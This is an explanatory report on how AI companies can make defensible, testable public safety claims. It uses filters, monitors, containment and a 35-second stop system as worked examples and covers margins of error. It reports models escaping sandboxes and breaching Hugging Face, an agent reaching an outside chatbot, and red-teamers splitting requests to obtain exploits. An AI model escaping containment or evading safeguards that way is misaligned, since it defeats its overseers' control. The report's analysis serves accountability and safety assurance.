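# Public claims about AI safety systems: what makes an external statement defensible

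## Public claims about AI safety systems and the people who rely on them

An AI safety system is any part of an AI product or organisation meant to prevent or detect harm, or an AI product sold for that purpose. Its operator is the organisation that builds or runs it and speaks for it in public. In most of the cases below, the operator is an American AI company, either Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. An external statement is anything an operator tells outsiders about the system, whether in a two-hundred-page technical document or an advertisement. People rely on these statements to decide whether to use a product, buy it, invest in its maker or regulate it, and they can seldom test the system themselves.

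### Five kinds of safety system

A filter checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic trained its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, on examples generated from written rules, for instance that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. In a January 2026 blog post, Anthropic reported that the first version had cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also reported that this version had increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

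A monitor watches AI agents, models that act through software tools, and alerts people when something looks wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their restricted environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and tested the new version on a simulation of the incident. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company found that the monitor could have raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This claim is hypothetical, and OpenAI already knew how the incident had unfolded. Its account of a real escape in September, which its monitors flagged within 15 minutes, is better evidence, though it is a single case.

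Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but how well these trained refusals seem to work depends a good deal on what surrounds the model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when testers reached it directly through the API. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds standing instructions to every conversation, the figure was 99.53%. The model therefore failed on about one request in 19 through the API and one in 210 on the website. Both figures exclude the separate filters that Anthropic runs on the released product.

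Containment means isolating a model from the outside world while its developer trains or tests it, usually in a software environment called a sandbox. After the July breach, OpenAI reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents OpenAI had set to attack those remaining services found vulnerabilities in almost every one, and that in September an agent in a supposedly internet-free training environment reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI has changed its claim accordingly. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company commits to training its frontier models with no live internet access and concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

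The last kind is an AI product that a company sells as a safety device. Anthropic offers business customers Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for people to review. The figures a buyer is likely to see are for the underlying model. Claude Mythos 5.2, which customers can use through the product, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It missed about 190, and the benchmark does not show how the product performs on a customer's own unexamined code. A miss can be worse here than in an ordinary tool, because a customer who gets a clean scan may stop looking for vulnerabilities.

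### Where the claims appear and who acts on them

Developers make their fullest safety statements in system cards and risk reports. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In periodic risk reports, a developer argues how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic publishes these separately from its model releases, and its August 2026 report covers all its models as of July 15. Safety claims also appear in compliance documents, which are a newer kind of publication. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Operators also make safety claims in research papers, blog posts, advertisements, testimony to legislators and securities filings (companies' disclosures to investors).

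A developer can describe the same result differently in a paper and in a blog post. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that, against the newer version of Anthropic's filter, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. In its blog post, Anthropic says that no tester has yet found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works across many queries. The two claims are similar, but the paper's would still be true if an attack had unlocked seven of the eight questions, and a reader of the post would have no way to know that.

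The post also gives a "detection rate" of 0.005 per thousand queries, which is how often attackers found a serious hole (once in 198,000 attempts). Below, the term has its more common meaning, the share of harmful cases that a safety system catches, so higher is better. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags or blocks.

Launch announcements condense safety claims even further. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company can offer Fable to everyone because it has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". The whole case for release depends on those safeguards being strong. Two months earlier, the company had written in the previous version's system card that it did not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

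People read public claims about AI safety systems for different reasons. A user wants to know whether to trust the product with a medical question or a private document. A corporate buyer has to compare suppliers, often without any in-house safety expertise. Investors and insurers want to price a risk, regulators want to know whether the operator has kept to the rules, and other researchers may build their own defences on a published result. Competitors read the claims too, and a company that spends heavily on safety is at a disadvantage if a careless rival can make similar claims more cheaply.

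### Verification and validation

Two professions use "verification" and "validation" differently, which matters for public statements. To an engineer, verification means checking whether a thing meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose.

A test of Claude Fable 5.1 shows how a safety filter can pass verification while its validation remains in doubt. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic contracted, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. In ten sessions, its testers split the job into small requests, each of which Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a second, less capable model supplying the crucial steps. The filter let through only what its specification permits in those sessions, so it passes verification. It is less clear that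 the filter passes validation, which depends on whether it prevents the misuse it was built to prevent, although Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided.

In assurance, which means checking claims so that others can rely on them, the main question is who did the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and proposes audits in which a third party does this. (Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a technical claim holds, given certain assumptions.) A company that writes "we verified our filter" may therefore be using the word correctly in the engineer's sense, while the public takes it to mean that someone outside the company checked the filter.

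In this report, as in assurance, internal validation means testing that the operator designs, runs and reports, including testing by contractors it directs. Independent verification means that a body the operator does not control checks a specific claim and can publish an unfavourable result. Most of the numbers quoted so far come from internal validation. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its system card in-house. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release, but the involvement of outside testers does not establish how much they could see. Some auditors therefore propose assurance levels, which are graded labels for how much a check covered and how much it took on trust.

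### Why outsiders cannot simply check

A user of Claude Fable notices when the filter blocks a harmless request, but only the attacker and perhaps the operator can see an attack that gets through, at least until harm follows. In the newest claim for this filter, Anthropic reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before, according to Help Net Security. Customers can confirm the drop in blocks from their own experience. But a laxer filter would also block less, so the claim depends on whether the safeguards are still as robust. Testing that takes skilled attackers and a lot of time, and Anthropic tested its newer classifiers with more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

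Outsiders can test a filter on a public product, but they can't test the monitors of internal agents or the containment of test models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, including an alert from a cybersecurity monitoring tool on June 27. The public learned of this two months later, on August 26, from a technical report that OpenAI, to its credit, published. Until then, outsiders had no means of contradicting a reassuring statement about those safeguards.

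Some of the secrecy is justified because the details of a safeguard can help people defeat it. But Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely includes what a checker would need: the exact conditions of a test, whether its result carries over to other conditions, and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Developers who give outsiders access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Outsiders without the company's conflict of interest therefore often lack its access. The product also keeps changing, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

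### The 2020 proposal for verifiable claims

Much of the present discussion starts from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), an April 2020 report by several dozen people from AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, was then at OpenAI and also led the 2026 paper on auditing. By the time of the report, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, and outsiders had little way to tell whether anyone followed them. The report compared the situation with air travel, where passengers trust the laws, institutions and technical practices that surround an aircraft manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety.

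"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposes that AI developers make verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood evidence and arguments can bear on. This definition doesn't require proof, but it excludes much of what companies like to say. The paper's examples of typical claims include a promise to follow specified data protocols, which an auditor could check, and "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", which would be hard for anyone to check. The paper describes vagueness as perhaps the most critical obstacle, since outsiders often cannot assess a claim with the limited information that developers publish.

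Ten recommendations followed, in three groups:

- For institutions, a task force on third-party auditing, red-team exercises (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws), bounties for people who report bias or safety problems, and more sharing of incidents.
- For software, requirements for audit trails, research into how models work inside, and tools for protecting private data in machine learning.
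- For hardware, security features in AI chips, precise accounting of the computing power behind a project, and public money for academic computing, so that researchers without commercial interests could test what industry asserts.

A safety case can be laid out in three parts, a structure taken from nuclear, aviation and defence engineering: the claim, the evidence, and the argument that links them. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. For a filter, the claim might be that it stops jailbreaks, and the evidence might be a set of failed attacks. The argument would need to include reasons to think those attacks resemble the ones real adversaries will try.

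*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* concedes in its conclusion that narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones, while the public mostly cares about the broad ones. For example, a system's score on a particular safety metric is easier to check than a claim that the system is "safe." The paper adds that nobody may bother to verify a verifiable claim, and that people harmed by a false one may lack the power to do anything about it. It expects regulation to be necessary in addition to verifiable claims.

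In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration says that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed, and that this responsibility should last as long as the systems are in use. The agency considered independent certification as one way to do this, but thought it impractical to require it for every AI system. It also took seriously the concern that licensing would favour established companies over newcomers.

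### A working definition of "defensible"

Verifiability is a property of a single claim, so writing or judging a whole public statement requires a broader test. In the rest of this report, an external statement is defensible if an informed sceptic can see what it claims, what supports it, who checked it and how sure to be, and if its omissions do not mislead an ordinary reader. This is the report's own working definition and has no legal standing.

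The definition includes two readers because a statement can be adequate for one and not the other. Suppose a company advertised that Claude Fable 5.1 responds harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests, with a link to the system card. The sceptic follows the link, finds the lower figure for the API and knows what to expect from it. A small firm that builds its own service on the API reads only the advertisement and expects roughly one failure in 210 harmful requests, although the bare model failed eleven times as often in the same test.

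An admission of weakness can be as defensible as a favorable claim. For example, Anthropic reported that its first classifiers remained vulnerable to two broad categories of attack. A statement can also meet the definition and later prove false, since a new jailbreak may overturn a claim that the operator worded and supported with care. If a company has not tested its monitor but claims that it works, the claim is indefensible even if it happens to be true. It may also be unlawful where the law imposes a duty of substantiation, which requires a company to hold adequate evidence before making a claim.

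## Wording a claim so that it can be tested

Suppose a company advertises that "our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests", based on one test. Company staff used 50 templates to write 2,000 prompts, all in English and all on one subject, such as chemical weapons. They sent each prompt as a single message to one version of the filter on one of the company's products, and the filter blocked 1,980. It also wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless prompts.

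The arithmetic is correct, but most readers will assume that the figure covers every dangerous subject, in any language, on everything the company sells. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes a measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. Here the instances are messages, the concept is blocking and the amount is 99%. The company measured that amount in a population of 2,000 prompts, then advertised it for a different population, all the dangerous requests its users might send. Extending the result from one population to the other is a statistical inference, and the company has given no grounds for it.

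### What the claim has to specify

A safety claim can be about a model on its own, the model with its safeguards, or the product as customers use it. Results can differ a lot between these. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 failed eleven times as often through the API as on the company's own website. If a claim refers only to "our filter", customers can't tell which products have it. The version and date also matter. Anthropic cut its filter's blocks by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so a false alarm rate for the older version does not apply to the newer one.

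A claim that uses the word "dangerous" needs to specify what is dangerous and where the threshold lies. Few people would dispute that a request for a nerve agent recipe is dangerous, but a question about how nerve agents affect the body could come from a medical student. Whoever writes the test prompts decides which requests count as dangerous, usually without telling the reader.

The claim also depends on who sends the requests. Someone who types a plain question is much easier to stop than someone who has spent weeks looking for a jailbreak. Unless the company's 50 templates included disguised requests, the 99% figure applies only to plain questions.

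A claim also depends on how results are scored. If the product shows half an answer before the filter cuts it off, one scorer may count that as a block and another as a failure. The company should publish its scoring rule and say whether the team that built the filter, a contractor or another AI model applied it.

A 99% figure on its own also lacks a baseline. If the model already refuses 98% of these prompts without any filter, the filter has made a difference to only about 20 of the 2,000. Comparisons with a rival or an earlier version are harder still. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, warns that using the same procedure on both systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, if the company trains its next filter on these 2,000 prompts and then repeats the same test, a higher score might only mean that the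 new filter recognises the prompts.

Finally, the claim should state coverage, the share of real traffic that passes through the safeguard. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it monitors its frontier models in "most" of the settings where it deploys them, inside and outside the company, and in every internal deployment where a model uses tools. An auditor could test the part about tools, but "most" is much harder to hold the company to because it could mean 55% or 95%. In August, OpenAI had estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity being monitored. That figure would be the same whether OpenAI monitored a tenth of its models' activity or all of it, though a hurried reader could mistake it for coverage.

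Developers already have advice on all of this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a review that extracted 730 items from 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, and reports agreement that communication and reporting are weak areas.

### How far a test result reaches

A company that has specified all these parts still has to show that its test supports its claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for this, drawn largely from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational testing. It distinguishes between measurements, evaluations and claims, which developers often treat as the same thing. A measurement assigns a value, such as the number of harmful answers a model gives to a set of medical questions. An evaluation interprets that value in context, for instance as a sign of how safely the model gives medical advice. A claim asserts something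 further, based on the evaluation, perhaps that the model is ready for use in clinics.

The first step in the method is to identify whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, such as the share of a given set of prompts that a filter blocks. A construct is an abstract quality, such as safety, robustness or trustworthiness, that a tester can measure only through indicators. The second step is to check whether the test measured the thing claimed. If it didn't, the company has to explain whether the result predicts the thing claimed directly or only through an intermediate construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the test measured.

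Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity to examine that gap. Their worked examples mostly concern science questions and reasoning, but the same checks apply to safety.

Content validity is how well a test covers the cases a claim is about. A test with questions only about chemical weapons has poor content validity for a claim about "dangerous requests", which would also include hacking and biological weapons. It may have good content validity for a claim about chemical weapons if the 50 templates cover the main ways of asking.

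A test has criterion validity if its result agrees with an accepted standard or predicts a later outcome. OpenAI's monitor is a rough example. The company's simulation of the July breach suggested that the monitor would catch an escape early, and in September its monitors promptly flagged a real one. This match is some evidence that the simulations are reliable, and repeated matches with real incidents would give OpenAI good reason to rely on them.

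A test lacks construct validity if it measures the wrong quality. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "sarin" could score 99% on the company's prompts without being able to tell a dangerous request from a history essay. To rule this out, the company needs to test its filter on harmless prompts that resemble the dangerous ones. The company's false alarm rate of 0.5% is informative if the harmless prompts came from chemistry students and historians, but nearly worthless if they were about holidays and recipes.

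External validity is whether a result carries over to other settings. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) gives an example of one that did not. A reporter asked five popular chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all five declined at first. The reporter then claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a quick list. Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Google's Gemini had listed candidates who fitted the voter's stated politics. A test that used only single messages, like the one behind the 99% claim, would have recorded all five chatbots refusing.

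The fifth kind, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on the result. If a school reads "99%" and stops supervising its pupils' use of the chatbot, the pupils may be less safe than if no claim had been made. Scores also create incentives. A team that has to raise its block rate can do so by blocking more of everything, including harmless requests.

A company can give some of the five kinds of validity more attention than others. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that content and external validity always need checking. Criterion validity matters most when the company measured one concrete thing and makes a claim about another, and construct validity matters most when the claim is about something abstract. They also argue for stricter standards when the stakes are higher, and ask for independent replication of high-consequence claims.

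The framework has no pass mark, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of example claims as subjective. They also concede that AI research has no agreed account of how abstract qualities relate to each other and to things testers can measure. Without one, a company will struggle to validate a claim that its product is "safe", however many tests it runs. But the researchers insist that an imperfect test can still support a narrower claim, so a company that has finished testing and cannot start again can narrow its claim to what its results support.

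### Rewriting the 99% claim

A version of the advertisement that matches the test might read:

> In March, our staff tested version 4 of the filter on our chat app. They sent it 2,000 requests for help with chemical weapons, written in English from 50 templates, each as a single message. The filter blocked 1,980 of them (99%). It also blocked 0.5% of harmless prompts. We have not tested it on other subjects, in other languages, in longer conversations or on our other products.

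The biggest change is probably the tense, from "blocks", which is a promise about the future, to "blocked", which describes what happened in March. The rewrite also replaces "dangerous requests" with the subject the staff tested, and it includes the false alarm rate because a filter that blocked every message would score 100% on the dangerous ones.

Few advertisements have room for nearly 70 words. A shorter version could read, "In our own test, our chat app's filter blocked 99% of English-language requests about chemical weapons." With a link to the longer version, this would serve both ordinary readers and sceptics. The company shouldn't shorten it further, because each remaining qualification prevents a misunderstanding that could hurt somebody.

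In drafting the long version, the company may also find that it hasn't recorded some of the facts it needs. It would have to find out what counted as a block and who decided, how many harmless prompts there were and where they came from, whether any of the templates tried to evade the filter, and how much of the app's traffic goes through version 4. If nobody knows, the company should say so in the statement. The 99% would also need a margin of error, which would be wider for prompts built from 50 templates than for 2,000 prompts written separately.

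### Pieces Technologies and the undefined error rate

In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over a number of this kind. The company sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination is incorrect or misleading output from an AI model. The company also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Healthcare Dive.

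These two limits are equal, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000. A hospital would therefore have needed to know how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one, and what unit the rate was based on, such as summaries or individual statements. Pieces had announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 summaries with a severe hallucination. If it is per statement, and each summary contains 20 statements, the same rate would mean about 1,080 severe hallucinations, which a hospital might not accept even if it would accept 54.

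The attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they had misled hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that he alleged a possible violation of the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its hallucination rate was accurate. It signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance" with no financial settlement, so the case did not establish whether the rate was accurate.

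Pieces agreed that its future marketing would clearly and conspicuously disclose how it defines the metrics it advertises, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye describes the alternative of having a third-party auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's office could rescind it after one year on request.

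On these accounts, the settlement allows Pieces to keep advertising a very low rate if it explains or substantiates the number. That is a modest remedy, and a company could define its metric perfectly and still measure it badly. But the definition is still necessary, because hospitals cannot compare the advertised rate with the errors their own doctors find unless they know what counts as a severe hallucination and what the company is counting.

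### When the 35 seconds begin

OpenAI published a much more precise claim in November 2026, after two incidents in which its models got around restrictions on their internet access. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". Each research job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job still has permission to continue. Once someone orders a stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests. The delay arises because the system stores permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests.

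This claim is good in that it has a number, a unit and a named system. The number is a maximum, so a single stop that took 50 seconds would disprove it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes a fuller definition from OpenAI, in which the clock starts when Control Room receives an instruction and stops when "further progress is no longer possible". Receiving an instruction is slightly different from deciding to intervene, because a person who has decided to stop a job still has to send the instruction.

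The time before the order to stop matters far more than the 35 seconds. In the September escape, a human reviewer acknowledged the monitor's alert, but the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and according to NDTV they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room could not have settled whether to stop the run and would have helped only after someone gave the order.

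OpenAI had set targets for the earlier steps in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the responsible teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour could therefore pass before the 35 seconds begin, even if everyone meets the targets. The delay might be much shorter in practice, since a monitor can now send the stop instruction itself.

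The claim is also narrower than a "kill switch" headline suggests. It covers research, and Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it serves to the public. It concerns model output, so the research program using the model may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. OpenAI adds that model output also stops if Control Room fails. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this protection already covered research on frontier models at the time of the announcement, and that OpenAI expected to extend it to other research within days.

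CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, no count of how often it has stopped a job and no figures on stops caused by false alerts. Readers therefore can't tell whether 35 seconds is the longest delay observed or a limit set by the design. OpenAI could make the claim clearer by adding that the figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do about it.

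### Which version of a chatbot a test reaches

Outside critics also have to specify what their claims are about. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services on questions that voters ask. NPR reported that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Across all subjects, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error. A newspaper could call any of these three figures "the error rate". Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers to voting questions, the worst result among the services for which NPR gives figures, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT.

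Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface in a separate internal study and found similar results.

Anthropic's objection is plausible because its own tests of harmful requests found a gap between the API and the website. But those tests measured whether Claude responded harmlessly, and a safeguard against chemical weapons would not correct a wrong registration deadline. As NPR reports it, Anthropic's statement did not identify the missing safeguards or give an error rate for the website, and the word "may" leaves it unclear whether any safeguards were missing. The nonprofit's reply is more relevant because it rests on a comparison of the two channels, but "comparable" is vague and could mean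 a difference of one percentage point or ten. On the published evidence, the nonprofit's argument is slightly stronger.

The same argument had broken out in February 2024 over a report on a test from the previous month. Researchers and election officials had put questions to five models through their APIs and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) acknowledged that testing through APIs does not exactly reproduce how people use chatbots, but considered it one way to gauge the answers they get. Meta complained that the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, and not Meta AI, its product for the public. Meta then put the same prompts to the public product, a step Anthropic apparently did not take in 2026. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*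 quotes Meta's result, which was that most responses directed users to official sources of election information. This addressed the complaint about which product was tested but changed the measure, because the researchers had scored accuracy and Meta counted referrals.

The companies' election policies would not have resolved either dispute. OpenAI's policy for the 2026 midterms describes ChatGPT as "designed to avoid behavior that would manipulate a user". This describes what the designers intended, so it would remain true even if the design failed. To settle the argument about Claude, Anthropic or the nonprofit would have to put the same questions to the API and the website on the same day, have the same people score both sets of answers for accuracy, and publish both error rates with a list of the safeguards active in each.

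## What test numbers allow an operator to say

A claim worded to match its test still needs a margin of error. In the running example, the filter blocked 1,980 of 2,000 prompts about chemical weapons in March. That count is exact for the March test, but the company and its readers introduce uncertainty when they use it to predict how the filter will treat prompts that the staff did not write.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in AI 800-3, its February 2026 document on evaluation statistics. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, defines "benchmark accuracy" as a system's performance on the fixed questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" as its performance across the wider set of similar questions. One model can score significantly higher than another on a test without good evidence that it would score higher on a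 new set of similar questions. An advertisement for a filter nearly always implies generalized accuracy, since no customer will send the company's own test prompts.

### The margin of error on 99%

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. Another draw would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how large that variation typically is:

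$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of prompts the filter blocked (0.99) and $n$ is the number of prompts (2,000), which gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 98.6% to 99.4%. The "95%" means that if the company repeated the test many times with new prompts, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the filter's true block rate.

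This formula becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%, which is where most advertised safety figures lie. If the filter had blocked all 2,000 prompts, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which NIST describes in its statistics handbook, avoids this. It contains every true block rate $P$ that would make the observed result unsurprising, in the sense that

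$$\frac{(\hat{p}-P)^2}{P(1-P)/n} \leq z^2$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for $P$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a filter blocks 1,980 of 2,000 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its block rate is about 98.5% to 99.4%. The filter might therefore let through anywhere from one request in 154 to one in 65. That is a respectable result for a single test if the 2,000 prompts are independent.

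### Fifty templates and 2,000 prompts

The 2,000 test prompts aren't independent, because the staff wrote 50 templates and made 40 variants of each. If a filter catches one version of a request, it will probably catch the same request with a different chemical's name. The 40th variant therefore adds much less information than a newly written prompt would.

Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people in each household. They calculate a design effect $D$ and divide the sample size by it to get an effective sample size $n^*$:

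$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n^* = \frac{n}{D}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts per template (40), and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a template. A correlation of 0 means that one variant's result doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that all 40 variants always have the same result. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 39 \times 0.5 = 20.5$, so the 2,000 prompts give about as much information as 98 independent ones. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, in Statistics Canada's journal, uses an adjusted sample size of this kind in place of $n$ in the Wilson formula. In the running example, this widens the interval to between about 94.5% and 99.8%.

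| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Effective number of prompts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 98.5% to 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 408 | 97.5% to 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 98 | 94.5% to 99.8% |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 91.1% to 99.9% |

(With 98 effective prompts, the simpler formula would give an upper limit of 101%, which is another reason to use Wilson's.)

The correlation of 0.5 assumed here is reasonable. Miller calculated ordinary standard errors and clustered ones, which allow for related questions, for Anthropic's models on three language benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each of 250 maths problems into several languages, and 1.10 times as large on a set of school reading questions. Using the design effect, these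 ratios imply correlations of very roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Variants of one template are probably more alike than different questions about one passage, so 0.5 might be low.

The company doesn't have to guess, because it can work out the clustered error from its own results. When the data come in groups, Miller's formula amounts to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

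where $s_i$ is 1 if the filter blocked prompt $i$ and 0 if it did not, $\bar{s}$ is the overall block rate, and $c$ runs over the templates. Suppose that all 20 failures came from one template, so that half of its variants got through. At the average rate, 39.6 of its 40 prompts would have been blocks, and it had only 20, a shortfall of 19.6. Each of the other 49 templates had 0.4 more blocks than average. Squaring these 50 numbers, adding them, taking the square root and dividing by 2,000 gives a standard error of 0.99 percentage points, more than four times the original 0.22. This case corresponds to a correlation of almost exactly 0.5. If instead 20 different templates each let one variant through, the standard error is about 0.17 points and the narrow interval is fair.

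Both cases produce the same 99%, but a customer would surely want to know which had occurred. In the one-template case, telling the customer that "one of our 50 templates beat the filter half the time" is more useful than giving any interval. If the company has room for only a general statement, it could write: "Our filter blocked 99% of 2,000 test requests. Because we built them from 50 templates, our estimate for similar requests is 94.5% to 99.8%." The statement needs the word "similar" because the interval doesn't cover other subjects or languages.

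### When a test finds no failures

Operators often report that a test found no failures at all. If a filter's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

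If a filter blocks all $n$ independent prompts in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/$n$. This is the rule of three, which works well once $n$ is above about 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A filter that blocked 2,000 out of 2,000 independent prompts might therefore still fail on up to one in 667. If the prompts were built from 50 templates, results may correlate within a template, and a test without failures gives the company no way to estimate how strongly. A cautious company would count templates instead of prompts and accept an upper bound of 3/50, or 6%.

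Showing that a failure rate is very low requires a very large test. Pieces Technologies advertised to hospitals a severe hallucination rate of "fewer than 1 in 100,000". To support that claim, a company would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, or about 474,000 with one failure. A doctor who spent two minutes on each summary would need 10,000 hours to check 300,000 of them, or about five years of full-time work. The 5.4 million summaries that Pieces said its software had produced would count towards the total only if somebody had checked them. If the company counted statements instead of summaries, it would need only 15,000 summaries of 20 statements each, but statements about the same patient are clustered, so they are not independent trials.

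OpenAI's monitor is at the other extreme. It promptly flagged the one real escape in September, but a monitor that catches only 5% of escapes would have a 5% chance of doing the same, so this success alone rules out very little. OpenAI has other evidence, including its simulations, and would be unwise to convert this case into a percentage.

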